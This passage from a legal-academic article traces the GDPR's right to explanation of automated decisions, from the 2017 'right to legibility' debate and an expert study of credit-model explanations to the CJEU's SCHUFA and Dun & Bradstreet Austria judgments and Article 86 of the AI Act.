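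| Accuracy | Technical | How well it works for new cases |
| Robustness | Technical | Whether similar cases receive similar explanations |
| Homogeneity | Technical | Whether fidelity is the same for different groups |
| Normativity | Legal | Whether it contains what the applicable laws require |
| Purposefulness | Legal | Whether it serves the purpose of those laws |
| Truthfulness | Legal | Whether it is accurate and complete |
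| Intelligibility | Legal | Whether its language and presentation are clear |
| Accessibility | Legal | Whether people can easily find and obtain it |

The developer begins with normativity and purposefulness, because the law and its purpose determine which explanation method is suitable. The developer then balances the technical requirements against truthfulness, intelligibility and accessibility. Truthfulness, for example, depends on fidelity and also on homogeneity, since an explanation method might describe a model's decisions about men more faithfully than those about women. Finally, the developer checks the result against the legal purpose and starts again if it falls short.

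Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues compare legibility with the understandability of an explanation, and cite Malgieri and Comandé's 2017 article for the trade-off between simplicity and detail. Legibility has a smaller role here than in the 2017 article, where it covered transparency as well as comprehensibility. Their mapping of legal requirements to technical properties makes the older idea more usable, because a developer can measure fidelity or robustness. The legal requirements remain matters of judgment, and Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues do not test their procedure on a real system.

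### A study with legal experts

In *The explanation dialogues*, researchers from Pisa and Southampton tested existing explanation methods on legal experts. Two of the researchers also worked with Comandé on the mapping, but neither he nor Malgieri was on this team. The team contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each.

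The experts had to imagine that they were legal advisers to a bank that used a machine-learning model to assess loan applicants. The researchers trained the model on German credit data, and it classified 81.5% of the test cases correctly. Each expert considered two refused customers, one whom the model had correctly classified as high-risk and one whom it had misclassified. For each customer, the expert saw a chart of the inputs that mattered most to the model overall, and two of these three explanations of the individual decision:

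- a chart of how much each input raised or lowered the customer's risk score (a method called local SHAP);
- examples of similar customers who would have received the loan (DICE);
- a rule that led to the refusal, paired with a rule that would have led to approval (LORE).

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They considered the overall chart the least useful because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. They disagreed about the other methods. A small majority thought the counterfactual examples from DICE would help a customer contest the decision, but the experts found them inadequate for checking whether it was lawful and fair. Several wanted plain text alongside or instead of the charts, and in two interviews the experts argued strongly for adding a justification. Their answers were nearly the same for the customer the model had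 classified correctly and the one it had misclassified.

These results support Malgieri and Comandé's view that disclosure alone does not make a system comprehensible. If specialists struggle with such charts, bank customers will probably struggle too. But only four of the nine experts assessed the LORE rules, and none of the participants was an ordinary applicant. The study also provides no evidence that the GDPR requires explanations, because the researchers assumed that contesting a decision requires some understanding of it.

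In her 2025 doctoral thesis, *A legal and technical assessment of the rights to information*, Bringas Colmenarejo combines this kind of expert evidence with a review of court cases and regulators' decisions. She also asks why the law imposes these duties on automated decisions but not on equivalent human ones.

### How other authors have used the article

*Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017) had 137 citations in Web of Science, a database of academic publications, according to a library record from late 2025. That is a substantial number for a law article, but it includes critics and passing mentions. Of the 58 citing works the record identifies, five appeared in *Computer Law & Security Review* and two in the computer science journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and one is Comandé's own 2025 article. The review by Iglesias and colleagues for the European Commission's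 Joint Research Centre also cited the article.

Many authors cite the article only as one side of the debate. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) lists it in a footnote with seven other works, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell cite it in similar lists without discussing legibility. Others use a particular point from it. *The explanation dialogues*, for example, cites it to support the claim that people must know how a model works and why it reached a decision before they can contest the decision.

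Few authors seem to have adopted or criticised the word "legibility". Kaminski and Malgieri use it for making a system understandable to a person who invokes her rights, as distinct from expert oversight of the whole system. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues mention it as a notion similar to understandability. Each of these papers has Malgieri or Comandé as a co-author. Selbst and Powles, and separately Brkan, defended much the same reading of the GDPR but called the right a "right to explanation", which is still the usual name.

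## What EU regulators and the Court of Justice decided

### The regulators' guidelines

The first official answers came from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities that advised on EU data protection law until 2018. It adopted guidelines on automated decisions on 3 October 2017, a month before Malgieri and Comandé's article appeared, and revised them on 6 February 2018. The guidelines showed how the authorities that enforce the GDPR meant to apply it, though they do not bind courts.

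The Working Party interpreted the scope of Article 22 much as Malgieri and Comandé did. A controller could not avoid the article by having an employee routinely apply the computer's results without influencing them. The employee needed the authority and competence to change the decision, and had to consider all the relevant data. The Working Party was more cautious than Malgieri and Comandé about marketing and prices. It thought that most targeted advertising would not affect people significantly enough to fall under Article 22, but that some might, for example if the advertiser exploited a known vulnerability. Personalised prices could count if they were high enough to shut someone out of a product or service.

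The Working Party's guidelines were less consistent on explanations, and a refused applicant and her bank could both cite them. Richard de la Tour (2024) quotes the main passages in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an opinion advising the Court of Justice. Some of the advice is close to legibility: controllers should find "simple ways" to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. They do not have to disclose the full algorithm, but they should give people enough information "to understand the reasons for the decision", and "complexity is no excuse" for withholding it. On the right of access, however, the Working Party asked only for "general information", such as the factors in the decision and their weight "on an aggregate level". It added that Article 15 concerns the envisaged consequences of the processing rather than an explanation of a particular decision, which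 was Wachter and colleagues' position.

### Credit scores as decisions

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 on 7 December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the company in the 2014 German case. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

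The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection. The scoring company would not have had to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how the company had calculated it.

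Malgieri and Comandé's argument about nominal human involvement concerns decisions that stay with the organisation whose employee approves them. In *SCHUFA*, the Court instead placed the decision at an earlier stage, with a different company. It did not rule on how much an employee has to do before a decision falls outside Article 22, so the judgment is little help to someone whose bank calculates its own scores and has an employee confirm them. In 2014 the German judges had found no automated decision because a human made the final choice about credit. After *SCHUFA*, a scoring company can no longer rely on that reasoning if the human usually follows the score.

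The Court also confirmed that Article 22(1) is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Regulators have since enforced the judgment. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, in September 2025 the Austrian authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consented.

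### A refused phone contract

*SCHUFA* left open what an explanation must contain. A court in Vienna referred that question to the Court of Justice in a case brought by a woman whom the Court calls CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, found that she could not afford it.

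CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company objected that it had a trade secret to protect. It had told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not enable her to understand her score and that the company had infringed Article 15(1)(h). The company told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to do so because it considered that the company had done enough. CK challenged the refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court.

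That court noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. The court reasoned that if people could not check such information, any controller could give them false information.

The court appointed an expert, who thought that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose at least:

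- the personal data it had used to form each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much, and what should happen if some of the information was secret or concerned other people.

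### The Advocate General's opinion

Advocate General Richard de la Tour gave the Court his independent, non-binding opinion on the case on 12 September 2024. He argued for a "functional" understanding of meaningful information, which means people must be able to use it to exercise their rights, including the right to contest the decision. To do that, he said, they need to know the essential elements of the method and the criteria, and to understand how these led to the result. He concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and the result.

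In his view, the controller should describe the method, the criteria and their weighting. People should also be able to check for an "objectively verifiable" link between the criteria and the result. But the controller does not have to disclose the algorithm, because people without technical expertise could not understand it. Anonymised examples of similar cases might help them more.

The opinion shows that Malgieri and Comandé had some influence on the case, though not much. Footnote 20 lists nine publications on the meaning of the clause, including those by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, by Selbst and Powles, and by Kaminski and Malgieri. The legibility article is not among them. Richard de la Tour does cite it twice later on:

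- Footnote 39 refers to page 257 of the article. It supports his remark that "meaningful" means both comprehensible and significant, and that some language versions of the GDPR emphasise one sense and some the other.
- Footnote 50 quotes the article's first page on algorithms that individuals find unintelligible.

He cites Selbst and Powles for the functional approach, a 2021 chapter by T. S. Cabral for the right to an explanation, and Brkan for the debate surrounding that right. The word "legibility" appears only in the title of Malgieri and Comandé's article.

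In paragraph 41 of the judgment, the judges adopted the point that the different senses of "meaningful" complement each other, for which the Advocate General had cited Malgieri and Comandé in footnote 39. This does not show that the judges relied on the article. They cited no scholarship, and they could have reached the same point by comparing the language versions of the GDPR.

### The judgment

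In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU followed the Advocate General on the main question. It held that, for automated decisions, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people exercise their rights under Article 22(3) effectively. Those rights would not fully protect people who could not understand the reasons for a decision before contesting it, so the Court recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" and repeated that this right covers both the mechanism and the result.

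The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and the controller cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse one.

The formula that the expert wanted would not meet this standard by itself, because the Court considered neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could instead find it sufficient for Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result.

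The requirement to explain what the controller "actually" did also covers the contradictory scores. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent the phone company a different profile from the one it showed CK, she could demand access to that profile. The company would also have to explain how it arrived at the real result and why that result differed from the score based on equal weighting.

The Court did not go as far as the Advocate General on two points. It held that the right to check the accuracy of one's personal data comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give access to the data themselves, and not from the clause on the logic involved. It also did not repeat his statement that an explanation should include the weighting of the criteria, so a controller could argue that it may withhold the weights as long as the person can understand the result.

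### The ruling and the positions of 2017

The judgment contradicts Wachter and colleagues' conclusion that people have only a right to be informed, because the controller now has to explain the result as well as the system. The judges agreed with them that Articles 13, 14 and 15 form a whole, but did not infer that Article 15 covers only what a controller can say before it decides. Wachter and colleagues had also treated the word "explanation" in recital 71 as evidence that Article 15 meant something else, whereas the Court used the recital to interpret the article. It did not discuss the Parliament's draft or national practice under the 1995 directive, on which Wachter and colleagues had relied heavily. Their point that a recital cannot create a duty by itself remains valid, since the Court found the right in Article 15. They had mentioned in 2017 that the right could be derived from that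 article, though they thought this unlikely.

The Court's judgment partly supports Malgieri and Comandé's argument. The Court requires information to be both relevant and intelligible, which roughly matches their combination of transparency and comprehensibility, and it reads the information clause together with the right to contest. Their argument leaves a gap when a national law authorises a decision without letting the person contest it. The Court avoids this gap because it holds that access must also serve other rights, including rectification, erasure and compensation, so an explanation is still due. In this respect the Court is closer to Selbst and Powles.

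The Court did not settle how much controllers have to reveal about implementation. The judges noted that the Vienna court had asked only about the "logic involved", not about the "significance" and "envisaged consequences" of the processing. Those last two phrases are the best textual support for a duty to explain how a controller uses its system in practice. CK can find out how Dun & Bradstreet scored her, but the Court did not decide whether anyone has to tell her what score the phone company required or how often its employees overruled the result.

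The Court's suggestion about varying the data resembles the counterfactual explanations of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, though the Court does not cite them. The Court gives it only as an example of what a national court could accept in a profiling case. Controllers may therefore explain their decisions in other ways, and they cannot assume that one counterfactual will always be enough. In the earlier loan example, a single counterfactual drew attention away from the incorrect payment record. A counterfactual also has to be calculated from the model actually used. If Dun & Bradstreet had calculated one from its equal weighting, CK would have learned how to improve a score that was already very good.

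### Who decides what is secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A controller that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores the expert had requested.

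This does not go as far as Malgieri and Comandé's view that data protection rights generally outweigh trade secrets. Richard de la Tour considered the recital of the Trade Secrets Directive that supports their view, but concluded that the GDPR calls for a balance in each case. The Court rejected the Austrian rule because a member state cannot fix the result of this balancing in advance. By the same logic, a national law that always favoured access would be invalid. The procedure is closer to Wachter and colleagues' proposal for a trusted third party to audit secret systems, except that the authority also decides what the person may learn.

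The Advocate General expected few conflicts, because a controller can usually give an intelligible explanation without revealing its algorithm. Malgieri and Comandé had made a similar claim about the reasons for individual decisions. If a conflict arises, the person may have to rely on the authority's assurance that the explanation is accurate. The Vienna court had asked what rights the person would have if only the authority saw the full information, but the Court did not specify any.

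CK's case also supports Edwards and Veale's doubts about individual rights as a remedy. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in her favour and the Court of Justice's judgment, and the Vienna court still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet should tell her.

### The law in December 2026

Article 22 still has its original wording, although the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. This would have changed little, since the Court already reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition with exceptions. A more important change would have let controllers treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That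 would have allowed more automated decisions, though people could still have asked for explanations under Article 15.

The member states seem to have resisted the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop them. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's list of its main points in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* includes the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but no change to Article 22. Talks between the institutions cannot start until the Parliament has agreed its own position. On 3 December, Pliauškaitė wrote in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the proposal was still going through the legislative process.

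The EU created a separate right to explanation in Article 86 of its 2024 AI Act. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

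The right in Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can help people whose cases a human really considered. The duty to explain the system's role also resembles Malgieri and Comandé's idea of implementation. But Article 86 covers only the listed uses, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It might not apply to the bank in the loan example, because a fixed formula with three weights may be too simple to count as an AI system.

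Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the compromise text delays "certain obligations" for the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86's own date may not have moved, because the article is in a section on remedies within the chapter on market surveillance, not in the chapter on high-risk systems. An organisation could still argue that nobody can use the right until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

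A Bulgarian court has already asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 of the AI Act. In *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that its automatic calculation of fees fell under that article. The Sofia District Court referred 17 questions in November 2024, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The first is whether a consumer has the right to know how the company generated his invoices and from which parameters. The customer is unlikely to succeed on Article 86, because it did not yet apply when the company sued him and billing is not an obvious high-risk use. Smith likewise concluded in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026) that neither this case nor the pending case C-245/25 could yet succeed on that basis.

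A newer Austrian case began as a dispute between a consumer group and an online retailer over automated credit checks. Westphal (2025), in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring*, reported that the Court of Justice would consider how far the GDPR's rules on automated decisions extend to such retailers. The judges may have to clarify when a company "draws strongly" on a score, a question they left open in *SCHUFA*.
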